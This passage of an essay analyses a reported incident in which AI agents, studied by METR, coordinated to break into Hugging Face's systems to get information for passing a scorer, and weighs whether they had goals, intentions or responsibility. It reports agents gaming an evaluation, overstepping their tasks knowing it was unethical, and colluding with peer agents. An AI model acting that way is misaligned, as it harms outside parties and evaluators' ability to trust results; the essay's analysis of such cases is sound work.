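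The motive also doesn't fit every agent. METR says that a general inclination to help their "peers" played a part in the agents' decisions to join. But a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one agent that decided to stay out after reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious.

METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants fuller investigations that would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged it. Until somebody does this, we can't tell whether training had given the agents a general tendency to pursue passing marks by any means, or whether they arrived at the plan mostly because of their situation. Even if no designer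 shared the agents' motive, it may have come from something that designers rewarded.

### Goal, intention and responsibility

Having a goal, intending what happened and being responsible for it are different things, but people easily infer each from the one before. Suppose somebody drops a ring into an empty can for safekeeping, and the planning collector throws the can away. The robot had the goal of getting the can into the bin, but it didn't intend to lose the ring, because nothing in it represented the ring. Whether anybody is responsible depends on other facts, such as whether the office manager had warned people that the robot would clear the desks that night.

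There is good evidence that the OpenAI agents had the goal of getting a passing mark, since they tried many different ways to get one and adjusted them to what they believed about the scorer. There is also good evidence that they intended to get into Hugging Face's systems. They wrote about doing so, coordinated their efforts and apparently saw it as a means to the information they wanted.

Saying that the agents intended to harm Hugging Face is a further claim. Nothing in the motive that METR describes suggests that they would have caused the harm if they could have got the same information without harming anyone. I think people should say that an agent intended an outcome only when there is evidence that it would have acted differently if that outcome had been guaranteed in some other way. Otherwise it is safer to say what goal the agent was pursuing and what it caused.

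Responsibility doesn't follow from either claim. METR reports that the agents realised their actions were unethical and outside their tasks. We would normally blame a person more for going ahead after realising this. Gervais and Nay would still not blame the agents, on the ground that they can't be punished or deterred. Developers can train a model with penalties, which looks a little like deterrence, but it is unclear whether retraining a model to stop doing something holds it to account or only repairs it.

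People can also be responsible for an outcome that nobody intended. On Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to keep its agents isolated, and it could answer without deciding whether the agents had a motive. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards from the investigation, so METR's conclusions about the agents' motive don't establish whether OpenAI was careless.
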